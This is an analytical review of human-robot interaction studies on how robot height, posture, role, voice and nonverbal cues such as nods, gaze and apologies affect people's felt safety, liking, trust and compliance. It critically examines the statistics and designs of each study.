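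The robot was a service table on wheels, built from modules so that the researchers could make it 95 or 132 centimetres tall without changing anything else. Forty-four students came to the laboratory, 22 for each height. Each did a short computer task, and the researcher then announced that the experiment was over and left to fetch the student's course credits. The table rolled in, stopped 110 centimetres from the student's armchair and presented a tablet with an invitation to answer 300 questions voluntarily. The student could stop after every 25 questions. A researcher drove the table with a PlayStation controller. This made it a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants take to be autonomous.

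Students answered an average of 132.9 questions for the short table and 80.6 for the tall one. The difference came from how long they kept going, since height had little effect on whether they agreed to start: 17 of 22 picked up the tablet from the short table and 15 of 22 from the tall one. If the averages include the students who never picked up the tablet, as seems likely from the statistics, those who did pick it up answered roughly 172 questions for the short table and 118 for the tall one.

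The evidence for this is borderline. Faber and colleagues report p = 0.05 and call the effect significant, but their test statistic, F(1, 40) = 4.00, gives a p-value of about 0.052, just above the usual threshold. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 105 questions. Students also reported less discomfort with the short table (1.87 against 2.74 on a nine-point scale), but that result is equally borderline. They rated the two tables almost the same for warmth (3.64 and 3.73) and competence (5.37 and 5.55).

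In interviews, no student mentioned the table's height as a reason for helping. They said they liked to help, were curious, or had an exam to revise for. But 14 of the 22 who met the short table described it positively, compared with 8 of 22 for the tall one. Faber and colleagues suggest that people do favours for a robot they find cute, but comply with tall humans because they seem powerful. They also suggest the short table may have seemed childlike and vulnerable, though they found no sign of this in the interviews.

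Another explanation is that some students felt uneasy near the tall table and stopped early to get rid of it. The table backed off a little when a student took the tablet, but it left the room only when the student put the tablet back. If so, the short table was easier to sit next to, not more persuasive. An experiment in which the robot left at once and collected the tablet later could distinguish between the two explanations.

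### When being tall does help

Height increased influence in an experiment with telepresence robots, which are screens on wheels that let someone far away take part in a meeting. Rae, Takayama and Mutlu (2013), in *The influence of height in robot-mediated communication*, seated 40 adults with their eyes 119 centimetres above the floor. A woman working with the researchers then joined each participant through a robot that placed her face either above or below the participant's eye level. The experimenter named one of the two as team leader.

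The pair had to agree on a ranking of nine items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert. The woman argued from a script, and her own ranking always started equally far from the participant's. When she was the leader, the final ranking differed from hers by an average of 4.8 points if she used the tall robot and 9.6 if she used the short one, so participants gave way much less to her when she used the short robot. When the participant was the leader, the robot's height made no detectable difference.

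So height strengthened authority that somebody had already assigned, but did not create any by itself. In a second task, the two divided imaginary sums of 100 dollars, and participants were no more likely to accept an unfair 75/25 split from the woman when her robot was tall. With the short robot, participants talked for 66% of the time, compared with 59% with the tall one, and came away with a better image of themselves. The desert task result needs to be replicated, because there were only about ten people in each combination of height and role.

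A later experiment with avatars supports the same conclusion. Walker, Szafir and Rae (2019), in *Influence of Size in Augmented Reality Telepresence Avatars*, gave 40 participants headsets that showed a remote partner either at life size or in miniature. Participants paid more attention to the life-size partners and were more influenced by them.

In both of these experiments a person operated the machine, and people may simply have responded to that person as they usually respond to tall people. Nobody was visible behind the table. The tasks also differed, since Rae and colleagues measured who won an argument and Faber and colleagues measured how much of a favour people were willing to do. Finding out which difference matters would take a single experiment with a tall and a short robot, each tested with and without a visible operator.

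A robot's height seems to affect how safe people feel more predictably than it affects the robot's influence over them. In the second experiment in *Making Appearances* (Joosse, Lohse and colleagues, 2021), either a 78-centimetre Magabot or a 163-centimetre Giraff drove up to each participant once. Both robots followed the same scripts and reached the same top speed of 0.69 metres per second. Among the 80 participants analysed, the short robot averaged 3.69 out of 5 for safety and the tall one 3.29. Participants did not rate the tall robot as more intelligent. The evidence for a difference in safety is weaker than these averages suggest, because the researchers used a one-sided test (a two-sided test gives p of about 0.06), the two robots were different products, and their sessions took place half a year apart.

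Joosse and colleagues also played engine noise through the robots. For some participants the noise grew louder as the robot sped up and quieter as it slowed down, and for others the volume stayed constant. The changing noise helped people work out when the robot would stop. It also made them like the robot more and consider it more intelligent, but it had no detectable effect on how safe they felt. The robot's height did affect how safe they felt, although it didn't help them predict when the robot would stop.

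Posture has a different effect from height, at least in pictures. For *Power-Posing Robots* (2022), Stein, Cimander and Appel showed 204 people photographs of NAO, a small humanoid. In some, NAO took an expansive pose, standing with its legs apart and hands on hips or sitting with its hands behind its head. In others, it held its arms together in front of its body, lowered its head and looked away. On seven-point scales, people rated the robot as more dominant in the expansive poses (3.1 versus 2.0) and more competent (4.2 versus 3.3). Neither the expansive poses nor editing the photographs to make the robot look 160 centimetres tall instead of 55 made it seem more threatening or eerie.

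A submissive pose may therefore make a robot seem somewhat less competent, which would be a problem for one that gives medical advice. The result on threat is harder to apply to meeting a robot in a corridor, because participants saw photographs and faced no risk of collision. Stein and colleagues also expect an adult-sized robot to seem more dominant in person.

### Peers, bosses and white coats

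A robot's role can also give it rank. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2021), a humanoid robot called Pepper tried to persuade people to change their answers in attention and memory tasks. It succeeded more often as a peer than as an authority, and more often when it offered rewards than when it threatened penalties.

The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* describes an experiment with 32 volunteers. Some met only Pepper, which acted as the researcher in charge. Others met Saunderson as the researcher, while Pepper helped them with the tasks. Everyone did three tasks twice, first with money for correct answers and then with fines for wrong ones.

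This set-up allows other explanations. A human researcher was present only when Pepper acted as a peer, and people may have trusted the robot's suggestions more because a person seemed to vouch for it. If the rewards always came first, practice or tiredness might explain part of the difference between rewards and penalties. Saunderson suspects people did not accept the robot as a legitimate authority, or felt threatened by it. The men seemed especially unwilling to follow it. In Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, Saunderson suggests the men may have felt a need to assert their autonomy, but calls this "a bit speculative".

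Other experiments had different results, and *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) reviews several of them. Sembroski and colleagues found that people were more likely to comply with a robot when they thought it had more authority than the experimenter. Hou and colleagues put each participant in a team with a human and a robot, and the teammate with authority had more influence, whether it was the human or the robot. Agrawal and Williams found that people obeyed a robot security guard more often when they perceived it as more humanlike. But Jois and Wagner found that people were less willing to comply when a robot handed out punishments.

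The kind of rank the robot had may reconcile these findings. In the researcher role, Pepper controlled people's money, which is closer to dominance than to prestige. Nobody told the volunteers that it was unusually good at memory tasks. A robot with a reputation for being right might have persuaded them easily, whatever its role, but Saunderson and Nejat did not set out to test that.

This matters for avatars with marks of expertise. A designer can give an avatar a white coat as easily as an experimenter can introduce a robot as the boss, but a coat mainly suggests medical knowledge, not control over rewards and punishments. People who resist a robot manager might still follow a coated avatar's advice about tablets. The fair test would show the same face giving the same advice in a coat and in a plain shirt, with some of the advice wrong. If people followed the coat equally often when the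 advice was wrong, it would be working as a status signal that told them nothing about quality. (Whether the law allows such an avatar a coat is a separate matter.)

### Who goes first through the door

Most designers think a robot should give way when it and a person need the same space. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) sets out test scenarios for mobile robots, and its ideal is a robot that people hardly notice. When the robot meets someone in a narrow space, it should yield early so that it doesn't intimidate them. At a crossing, it has to slow down and stop until the person is out of sight. At a narrow doorway, it waits outside if the person gets there first.

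This test treats deference very differently from a crouch, because a robot passes by giving people space and can fail however humble it looks. When a person sees the robot stop or move aside early, they don't have to infer whether it is inclined to yield in that encounter, because the way is already clear. A robot can still give too much space. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) describes experiments by Pacchierotti and colleagues in which robots that passed too close invaded people's personal space, while those that made very wide detours seemed inefficient.

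When a robot really gives way to someone, the movement can also carry a social meaning. Senft, Satake and Kanda (2022), in *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?*, observed that people passing each other in narrow corridors rotate their bodies and slide sideways. They built both movements into a robot and tested variations with 23 participants. The participants preferred a robot that rotated as it passed, and rated it as warmer when it slid aside. Sliding aside is a hard warmth signal to fake, because a robot can't slide out of somebody's way without giving them room. Rotating frees space only if the robot is narrower from one side than from another.

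Sometimes a robot has a good reason to insist. In *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021) wrote fifteen strategies for a cleaning robot that needs somebody to make room. The robot could explain its goal, point out the benefit of cooperating, joke, appeal to empathy, move closer, give an order or make a threat. They tested the strategies online, with 61 people imagining a train station and 93 imagining a home.

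Friendly and neutral strategies were more acceptable and more effective than negative ones. Commands and threats frightened some people or provoked reactance, the urge to resist when somebody limits one's freedom. Responses to appeals to empathy varied with the setting or with whether a robot or a human was asking. In the train station, politeness and trust predicted whether people found a strategy acceptable, but interpersonal power predicted whether they complied. People might therefore accept a polite robot's request and still not move out of its way. Nobody in these experiments faced a real robot, so the compliance figures are less certain than the opinions.

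Babel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a small robot claimed the right of way at a real doorway without speaking, and people gave way only about half of the time. They mainly wanted to get through quickly, and some would have liked the robot to ask. The robot might have done better if it had looked worried. In an experiment by Moshkina that Faber and colleagues summarise, people responded earlier and faster to a robot's evacuation requests when it showed nervousness and fear. Showing weakness gave that robot more influence, which would be useful in a real fire, but a company could use the same display to hurry shoppers towards a till.

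Robots that always give way can also disadvantage the people they work for. Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) imagine a delivery robot that arrives at a small elevator where somebody is standing with shopping. The robot may be running an errand for someone who will have to wait longer if it lets the shopper go first. In *The Human Behind the Robot*, Babel, Hock and colleagues (2024) argue that treating service robots as low in status can push the people they represent to the back of the queue. If a man who can't leave his flat sends a robot for his medicine, every passer-by who steps in front of it delays him. Crouching would make this worse if it encouraged people to assume that nobody was waiting for the robot.

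People may also care more about having control than about how a robot explains itself. Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025), in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution*, studied disagreements between a user and a robot about how to do a task. Users trusted the robot more when they had more control over the outcome, but the robot's explanations had no significant effect. This is encouraging for anyone who wants deference to be real, because a robot that hands over control is actually conceding something, not just sounding respectful while it does what it was going to do anyway.

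### The assistant that would blush

Voice assistants have been the most widespread deferential machines, although they have no body to bow with. UNESCO's 2019 report *I'd Blush If I Could* is named after the reply that Siri, Apple's assistant, used to give when a user called it a sexist insult. UNESCO argued that companies were presenting assistants as obliging young women, with female voices by default and apologetic or flirtatious responses to abuse. This could teach users, including children, to expect women to be available, patient and grateful for orders, UNESCO warned. It recommended that companies stop making assistants female by default.

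Companies defended female voices by saying that customers preferred them. That may be true, but the preference can itself come from the stereotype, so it doesn't answer the complaint. A better objection is that it's hard to prove that assistants cause people to treat women worse. Someone who is rude to both an assistant and female colleagues may have been rude already. Showing that the assistant made things worse would take a long experiment in which different people lived with different voices.

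The complaint also combines the voice and the script, which designers can vary separately. The script makes the assistant submissive, whether the voice that says it would blush is male or female. Apple has changed both. It had already replaced the blushing line with a flat statement that Siri didn't know how to respond, and in 2021 it stopped giving English-speaking users a female voice by default and asked them to choose one during set-up. Newer assistants built on language models usually offer a choice of voices too, and somebody can rewrite their instructions in a minute. A user who wants a servile female assistant can therefore still have one, but it is less often the default.

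A feminine voice may also give a machine some influence. McClurg's review includes an experiment by Siegel and colleagues in which a robot asked museum visitors for donations. Men complied significantly more often when the robot sounded female, while women responded equally to both voices. Treating a deferential-sounding assistant as purely passive would be a mistake, particularly if it also recommends products.

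### Felt safety, liking and compliance

Researchers often discuss all these results under one heading, such as acceptance. The table separates what people felt, what they thought of the machine and what they did.

| Outcome | Better result for the smaller, lower or less commanding machine | No detectable difference | Better result for the larger or more commanding machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safety or comfort | Crouching Spot (Hashimoto and colleagues); short table (Faber and colleagues); short Magabot (Joosse and colleagues) | Threat from NAO's pose or size in photographs (Stein and colleagues) | None |
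| Liking and other impressions | More positive descriptions of the short table (Faber and colleagues) | Warmth and competence of the two tables (Faber and colleagues); likeability and intelligence of the Magabot and Giraff (Joosse and colleagues) | Competence of NAO in expansive poses (Stein and colleagues) |
| Compliance and other behaviour | Questions answered for the short table (Faber and colleagues); answers changed for Pepper as a peer (Saunderson and Nejat) | Distance kept from Spot (Hashimoto and colleagues); picking up the tablet (Faber and colleagues); dividing money (Rae and colleagues) | Desert rankings when the remote partner led through a tall robot (Rae and colleagues); influence of life-size avatars (Walker and colleagues) |

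The evidence is most consistent on felt safety. Three different machines seemed safer or more comfortable to people when they were low or short, although two of the three results are statistically marginal. It is reasonable to expect a crouch to reassure most people, but less reasonable to expect it to change their path. Only one of these experiments tracked both feelings and paths, and it found no change in people's paths.

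How much people like a robot does not reliably predict whether they will comply with it. The two tables scored almost equally for warmth, yet students answered about 50 more questions for one than for the other. People can also obey a machine while objecting to it. In the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), researchers describe having a robot order people to continue dull jobs such as renaming files. The participants knew they could leave at any time, and many told the robot so and argued with it, but they kept renaming files.

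## Do warm gaze, nods and tone earn trust, and does it last?

In 2012 the psychologist David DeSteno and colleagues published two experiments on how people decide whether to trust a stranger with money. Both strangers were students in the first experiment, and one of them was a robot in the second.

### The gestures that went with selfish play

Eighty-six students at Northeastern University in Boston talked in pairs of strangers for five minutes, either face to face or by online chat. They learned the rules of the game they would play together only after talking. Each player got four tokens, worth one dollar each if kept and two dollars each to the partner if given away. If both players gave everything away, each earned eight dollars. If one gave everything and the other kept everything, the giver earned nothing and the other earned twelve dollars. The players also guessed how many tokens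 their partner would give.

Students who had met face to face guessed about 37% more accurately than those who had only typed to each other, though they were no more generous. The evidence for the difference in accuracy is borderline, with F(1, 41) = 3.99 and p just above 0.05.

Coders then counted twelve kinds of movement by 42 students in the videos of the face-to-face conversations. No single movement predicted how generous a student would be, but a set of four did. Students who more often touched their hands, touched their faces, crossed their arms and leaned away gave fewer tokens (p = 0.03). But the researchers chose this set partly by looking at which movements went with giving in the same data, and twelve movements can make 495 sets of four, so the result could easily be luck. They called this stage exploratory.

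Smiles and nods were among the twelve movements, and the students averaged about 19 smiles and 18 nods in five minutes. Neither made the final set, so the movements that designers usually give to warm robots did not help predict how somebody would play in this friendly setting. DeSteno's team suggest that nodding and leaning forward may predict more in settings where people expect others to cheat.

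### Nexi crosses its arms

People fidget without noticing, so even a trained actor can't add four gestures to a conversation and keep everything else the same. DeSteno's team therefore used a robot for the second experiment: Nexi, a humanoid from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It is about 1.2 metres tall and has a movable jaw, eyebrows and eyelids.

Sixty-four people from the Boston area each talked with Nexi for ten minutes and then played the token game with it. Two hidden operators controlled the robot, so this was another Wizard of Oz study. For 31 people, Nexi made each of the four gestures one to three times. For the other 33, it made ordinary conversational gestures instead, and the researchers kept the total movement similar in both groups.

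People who saw the four gestures rated Nexi about 0.7 points less trustworthy on a seven-point scale. The less they trusted it, the fewer tokens they expected from it and the fewer they gave. The effect on giving was small, a loss of about a fifth of a token out of four through lower trust, based on multiplying the coefficients in the researchers' statistical model. People liked Nexi equally well in both conditions. Liking, stated trust and reliance (what people stake on a machine) can therefore change separately, and a company that only asks customers whether they like the robot will miss a drop in trust or reliance.

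The Nexi experiment confirmed that people distrust someone who makes these four gestures. It could not confirm that selfish people make them, because Nexi was neither selfish nor generous. The evidence for that still comes only from the 42 students from whom the researchers originally picked the gestures. Scientific American's *Psychologists Uncover Hidden Signals of Trust* presents this research as evidence that first impressions can be quite accurate, which the Nexi experiment doesn't support. A full replication would film new pairs of strangers and check whether the gestures predict how they play.

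Nexi matters to the question of honest signals because it had no intentions to reveal. The researchers assigned its gestures at random, and the woman who supplied its voice did not know which ones a colleague was triggering. In the terms of the first section, a generous Nexi and a selfish one would have crossed their arms equally often, so the gestures should not have changed people's expectations. They did, and DeSteno's team leave open whether people credited Nexi with a mind or just used the gestures automatically, as they would with a person.

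A company could easily exploit this by leaving the four gestures out of its robot's behavior. Scientific American makes a similar point about people, that deceivers can also learn from research on trust what to hide. The students in the first experiment had no reason to hide anything because they didn't know about the game while they were talking, whereas a robot's designer knows what the robot is for from the start.

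### When Pepper began to interrupt

People talked with the robot Nexi for ten minutes, then decided how much to give without having seen whether it was useful. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) let people work with a robot for much longer and then made it unreliable.

In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory with Pepper, the humanoid from the persuasion experiment in the last section. A hidden operator ran it from a script. For half of the men, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured things like "uh-huh" while it listened. For the other half, it followed the same script without moving.

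Each man had three interactions with the robot, Pepper. Each interaction opened with four minutes of small talk about travel, music, food or superpowers. Then the man imagined being stranded on a desert island and picked the most useful of three items, and Pepper argued for one he had not picked. Finally, he ranked five paintings, listened to Pepper's critique and could change his ranking. In the first two interactions, Pepper stayed on the subject and argued sensibly. In the third, it interrupted, asked the man to repeat himself, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with illogical reasons. The men filled in a questionnaire after each interaction, and the researchers counted from video how often the men had changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion.

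Once Pepper started making mistakes, its influence over the men's choices fell by more than half. Their stated trust also dropped sharply, whichever version they had met. The expressive version had engaged them more, but its nods and eye contact did not prevent the loss of trust.

This is a fairly good case of trust tracking reliability. The men followed Pepper when it argued well and mostly stopped when it argued badly. But the errors were hard to miss, and some were errors of manners, though a rude adviser can still be right about which item to take to a desert island. Pepper's script did not include the more worrying case of a robot that nods, waits its turn and is wrong about something the listener can't check.

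It is less clear whether the expressive robot lost more trust than the motionless one. According to George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it*, trust fell faster and more dramatically with the expressive version, while Drexel University describes a sharp drop for both alike. Four of the researchers (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) write in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* that, despite the title, errors damaged both trust and the robot's influence whether or not it was expressive. They say expressiveness instead changed how people's brains handled the errors.

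The robot's influence fell in both groups, but the link between trust and behaviour differed. Among men who met the expressive robot, those who trusted it less also followed its suggestions less. Among men who met the motionless robot, trust and behaviour were only loosely linked. Perhaps these men judged each argument on its merits and ignored it when it made no sense, whatever they felt about Pepper in general.

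But a link that appears in one small group and not in another is easy to overrate. With 25 men in a group, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. If the correlation were 0.45 with one robot and 0.35 with the other, only the first would be significant, even though the groups hardly differed.

### What the hormone and brain measurements add

The researchers measured oxytocin in saliva the men gave at three points. Newspapers often call oxytocin the love hormone because it rises between couples, parents and children, and close friends. It also rose when Pepper became annoying, when it should have fallen if it simply measured affection. During the expressive robot's errors, men with more oxytocin trusted the robot less and took less of its advice. Topoglu and colleagues interpret this as vigilance, a heightened sensitivity to a partner who is breaking the rules.

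News.at's *Hormon Oxytocin kann misstrauische Männer vertrauensseliger machen* (2026) reports on a University of Zurich experiment in which oxytocin increased trust, but only in men who were distrustful by nature. It adds that scientists have argued for over twenty years about whether oxytocin strengthens trust at all. The Zurich and Pepper results can both be right, since a hormone can make wary men more trusting in one setting and accompany suspicion in another. A manufacturer therefore can't take a rise in oxytocin as proof that customers are bonding with its robot.

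The men also wore a forehead sensor that uses light to track oxygen levels in the brain, a method called functional near-infrared spectroscopy. The researchers monitored the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which tracks uncertainty and broken expectations, and the medial prefrontal cortex, which helps people work out what somebody else intends. When the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in both areas, and the activity in the two became more closely linked. This did not happen with the motionless robot.

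Ayaz and colleagues conclude that people treat a moving robot's mistake as a social offence and a still robot's mistake as a malfunction. That is plausible, but the same brain areas might also work harder because a robot that nods warmly while saying things that make no sense is difficult to follow. In exploratory analyses, and only with the expressive robot, closer coupling between the two areas predicted more oxytocin, more oxytocin predicted less trust, and less trust predicted less influence. This full chain needs a new experiment designed to test it.

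Another weakness is that the faulty interaction always came last, after the men had already spent a long time answering questions with a sensor on their foreheads. Tiredness or boredom could have lowered trust by then, and hormone levels can drift over an afternoon. Topoglu and colleagues also report analyses with a counterbalanced order, which pointed in the same direction but gave only weak support. All the participants were young men, the researchers used one model of robot, and their sensor could not reach the deeper parts of the brain. One of the researchers, Ayaz, owns a small share in a company that makes such sensors.

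### Whether charm excuses mistakes

Some older results seem to contradict the Pepper experiment. Robohub's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016) describes a student project with the humanoid assistant BERT2. The project suggested that users trust an expressive, communicative robot more, even if it makes mistakes. In the World Economic Forum's *We find faulty robots more likeable. This is why* (2017), participants noticed a robot's mistakes but liked it more than a flawless robot, and they did not consider it significantly less intelligent.

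Trust in Pepper fell compared with its own earlier level, while BERT2 did well compared with a less communicative robot. These are different comparisons. If trust in a charming robot drops from 80 to 60 and trust in a plain one drops from 60 to 50, the charming robot has lost more trust but still ends up ahead. The faulty robot's advantage was also in how much people liked it, which, as with Nexi, need not affect what they would entrust to it.

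The BERT2 project also found that users may lie to an expressive robot to avoid hurting its feelings. If so, a company whose robot asks customers how it did will get flattering answers, and the more expressive the robot is, the less the company will learn from them about the robot's mistakes.

*A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. On average, humanlike features had a medium-sized positive effect on people's responses to robots. Most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot, but the meta-analysis found no benefit for how well people performed a task with it. The average covers humanlike bodies and faces as well as behaviour, so it doesn't isolate the effect of nods or gaze.

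### Persuasion by gaze and gesture

Adults tend to follow a robot's suggestions more when it moves expressively. *Emotionally Expressive Robots* (Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reviews several experiments on this. In early ones, people complied significantly more with a robot that used nonverbal cues than with one that didn't, and body movements persuaded them more than vocal cues alone. Kühnlenz and colleagues found that an expressive robot head could make adults more helpful towards it. Takahashi and colleagues had people play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game much like DeSteno's, with a humanoid robot that had no elaborate facial expressions. Its full-body movements were enough to establish cooperation.

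But in another cooperative game, in which players entrust coins to each other, Becker and colleagues found that people were less trusting and cooperative with a robot that used expressive, emotional gestures than with a neutral one. Zibetti and colleagues suggest that the setting matters, since a partner's smile and an opponent's smile can mean opposite things. According to Euronews' *Don't look now* (2021), a robot's gaze can also slow people's reactions, which would be a drawback in a robot that works beside people in a warehouse.

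More compliance can leave people worse off. De Visser, who worked on the Pepper experiment, argues in George Mason University's account that trust has to be "calibrated rather than simply maximized". As an invented example, suppose a robot gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong. When it keeps still, people follow 60 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones. When it looks at them and gestures, they follow 72 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. Compliance rises from 65 to 86 because people follow 12 more right pieces and 9 more wrong ones. If following a wrong piece does twice as much harm as following a right piece does good, the gestures leave people worse off, because 12 − (2 × 9) = −6.

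If people followed 72 of the robot's right suggestions and only 2 of its wrong ones, the gestures would be helping them tell good advice from bad. That could happen only if the robot gestured differently when it was likely to be wrong. An experimenter has to include some wrong advice to test this, as with the avatar's white coat in the last section.

### A frown about a bead

Children may be especially quick to adapt to a robot's displays. Zibetti and colleagues asked 22 children aged 6 to 11, from a school in Paris, to design a necklace with QTRobot, a 63-centimetre humanoid with a screen for a face. The child chose a coloured bead and showed it to the robot, which responded with a wordless happy or sad display. The child could then keep the bead or swap it for another. Each child did this twelve times, and the robot sometimes used only its face, only its body, or both.

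The children kept the bead after 117 of 132 happy displays and swapped it after 124 of 132 sad ones. They went along with the robot in 92% of trials when it used only its face, 92% when it used only its body and 90% when it used both, so combining the two did not help. But nearly every child responded to the face or body alone, which left little room for the combination to make a difference.

The happy trials are weak evidence of influence, because a child who has just chosen a bead would probably keep it anyway. The sad trials are more convincing, but Zibetti and colleagues did not include a neutral robot, so they could not measure how often children swap beads without prompting. The children may also have thought that, under the rules of the game, a sad robot meant "try again". Zibetti and colleagues call the results of this pilot study preliminary.

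The experimenters had set QTRobot's sequence of happy and sad displays in advance, so its reactions did not depend on which bead a child chose. The children were being considerate of preferences the robot did not have. This did no harm when they were making a necklace, but a frown could work just as well when a child was about to put the robot away or decline to buy it an accessory.

### An avatar that nods on a timer

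Good listeners nod and say "mhm" to show that they are following. Linguists call these signals backchannels. Gedeus, Good and colleagues (2026), in *TANDE*, tested whether backchannels make an avatar a better listener. Thirty-six people aged 18 to 25 each had three conversations of about seven and a half minutes with a female avatar, about something stressful in their past, last week or future. In one, the avatar looked at them but otherwise stood still. In another it nodded and gestured, and in a third it also said "mhm". The same language model wrote the avatar's replies each time, following instructions to be warm and non-judgemental. It also received an estimate of the person's emotion from a webcam.

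The avatar produced its nods and sounds on a timer. Gedeus and colleagues calculated from a large collection of recorded conversations that young adults produce about eight backchannels for every minute their partner speaks. They programmed the avatar to produce one about every seven seconds, with some random variation, as long as the microphone had picked up speech in the last second or two. What the person was saying made no difference, so a nod showed only that the microphone had recently picked up speech.

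One participant nevertheless praised the avatar because it "nodded during key emotional moments". The avatar nodded on a timer, every seven seconds, so some nods were bound to coincide with the emotional parts of the story, and the participant inferred a connection. Another participant, who heard an "mhm" triggered by the same timer, said it made the avatar seem more synthetic, "since I knew this wasn't honest feedback".

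The signals had no detectable effect on how people rated the avatar for rapport, empathy or engagement. The still avatar scored slightly higher on rapport and engagement, but the differences could easily be due to chance. When asked which version they preferred, 14 people chose the one that only nodded, 12 the still one and 8 the one that also said "mhm", while 2 had noticed no difference. Women rated the avatar higher than men did for rapport and empathy in every condition.

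Twenty-five of the 36 described the nods positively in their comments, so people can say they like a signal without rating the listener higher. The experiment could have missed a small effect because the researchers based their sample size on a ten-person pilot. They also did not measure whether anyone trusted the avatar's suggestions or acted on them.

The content of these signals may matter more than their frequency. Gedeus and colleagues describe an experiment by Arjmand and colleagues in which an avatar matched its words, facial expressions and head movements to the user's emotion. People rated it higher for empathy and trust than an avatar that gave neutral signals. Such a response is at least connected to something about the user, but it shows only that the software has classified a face and processed some speech. Anyone who infers from this that the avatar will give sound advice or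 keep a secret is guessing.

Many participants complained about the timing of the avatar's "mhm", and one felt constantly cut off. A developer could fix this with software that predicts when a human listener would respond. The avatar would then seem to understand much better, but it would not actually understand any better unless the timing depended on its understanding.

### A sad face and an apology

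Robots can also use warmth after a failure. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, had 30 students at Virginia Tech work with a four-legged robot that carried an arm, a speaker and a small screen. In one task it fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it went to count the bricks left in storage. In both, the robot first succeeded and showed a glad face. It then failed, as the researchers had planned, showed a sad face, apologised aloud and asked for a second chance.

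The students filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire after each event. The table gives their average scores out of 100.

| Moment | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Before working with the robot | 65.3 | (same) |
| After success and a glad face | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After a sad face and an apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause for reflection | 65.2 | 61.0 |

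In the fetching task, the robot lost 19.5 points when it failed and regained 8.6 after it apologized, or 44% of the loss. In the counting task, it regained 38%. The gains mostly lasted through the pause, but the pause was only minutes long. The Nexi, Pepper and TANDE experiments were also short, so none of them shows whether a warm display still raises trust after a month of daily use.

Trust closely followed the robot's performance until the apology. It then rose, although the robot had done no more fetching or counting. A person's apology can be evidence that they will do better, because someone who admits a mistake will often take more care next time. This robot was following a script, and would have apologised just as sadly if it were going to fail every time.

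Some of the recovery comes from the questionnaire, which asks whether the robot is friendly and supportive as well as whether it is reliable. In the fetching task, warmth scores climbed back to the high 70s after the apology, while competence scores rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. Much of what Naderi and colleagues call trust repair is people finding the robot pleasant again. The rise of about ten points in competence is harder to justify, because showing a sad face does not improve the robot's ability to carry bricks.

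The apology may also explain less of the recovery in trust than it seems to. Every student received one, so we don't know how much trust would have recovered with time alone. A group that received no apology would show this, and a group that saw the robot succeed again without apologising would show whether success restores trust better than an apology does. Apologies may not work on everyone either. Among the five students with the most negative attitudes to robots, trust fell further after the first apology, though five people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

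### Choosing a face for a cushion

People may not want displays they can read. At the University of Glasgow, Shaun Macdonald and Josh Yip gave 24 volunteers augmented-reality headsets that added faces and voices to Qoobo, a cushion-like robot with a swinging tail. Robohub's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026) reports that the faces included animal, robot, emoji and anime designs, as well as a simple pair of eyes. The voices included cat noises, humanlike sounds, music and the nonsense speech of the Animal Crossing video games. Volunteers ranked the combinations by how clearly they expressed an emotion, how much empathy they inspired and how well they suited the robot.

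Animal-like faces and anime-style faces did best. Faces conveyed emotion better than sounds did. The volunteers found humanlike sounds easier to interpret than animal sounds, but liked them less. They said that reading the robot's emotions correctly was very important to them, but this had little influence on which designs they preferred.

The experiment measured the appeal of an anime-faced cushion, not whether anyone would rely on it for anything. That hardly matters for a cushion, but a company that chose a care robot's face by asking people which one they liked would have little reason to choose a face people could read correctly.

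## Can people tell when a display does not match what the system will do?

Signs such as a brief frown or a strained voice may give away a person whose smile is false. In 1969 the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen called this leakage. They argued that a feeling people want to hide can show in the parts of their behaviour they control least. A robot that plays a recorded crouch isn't trying to hide a feeling, so anyone who watches it for slips is relying on a process it may not have.

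### How well leakage works in people

Leakage is a weak guide even to other people. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined results from 24,483 people who had judged, without training or special equipment, whether somebody was lying. They were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 47% of lies, but also mistook 39% of truths for lies. A verdict of "liar" therefore multiplies the odds that someone is lying by 0.47/0.39, or about 1.2, whereas the informative crouch in the first section multiplied the odds of yielding by 9. People also did better with lies they could hear than with lies they could see, which suggests that a robot's posture may be of little help.

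*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) considers whether people miss lies because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few good signs to find. *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) strongly supports the second explanation by comparing meta-analyses of particular cues. The table shows how much lies and truths differed on some of these cues, in standard deviations.

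| Cue | 1981 meta-analysis | 2003 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Vocal pitch | 2.26 | 0.21 |
| Pupil size | 1.49 | 0.39 |
| Blinking | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Touching oneself or fiddling | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Eye contact | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Smiling | 0.09 | 0.00 |

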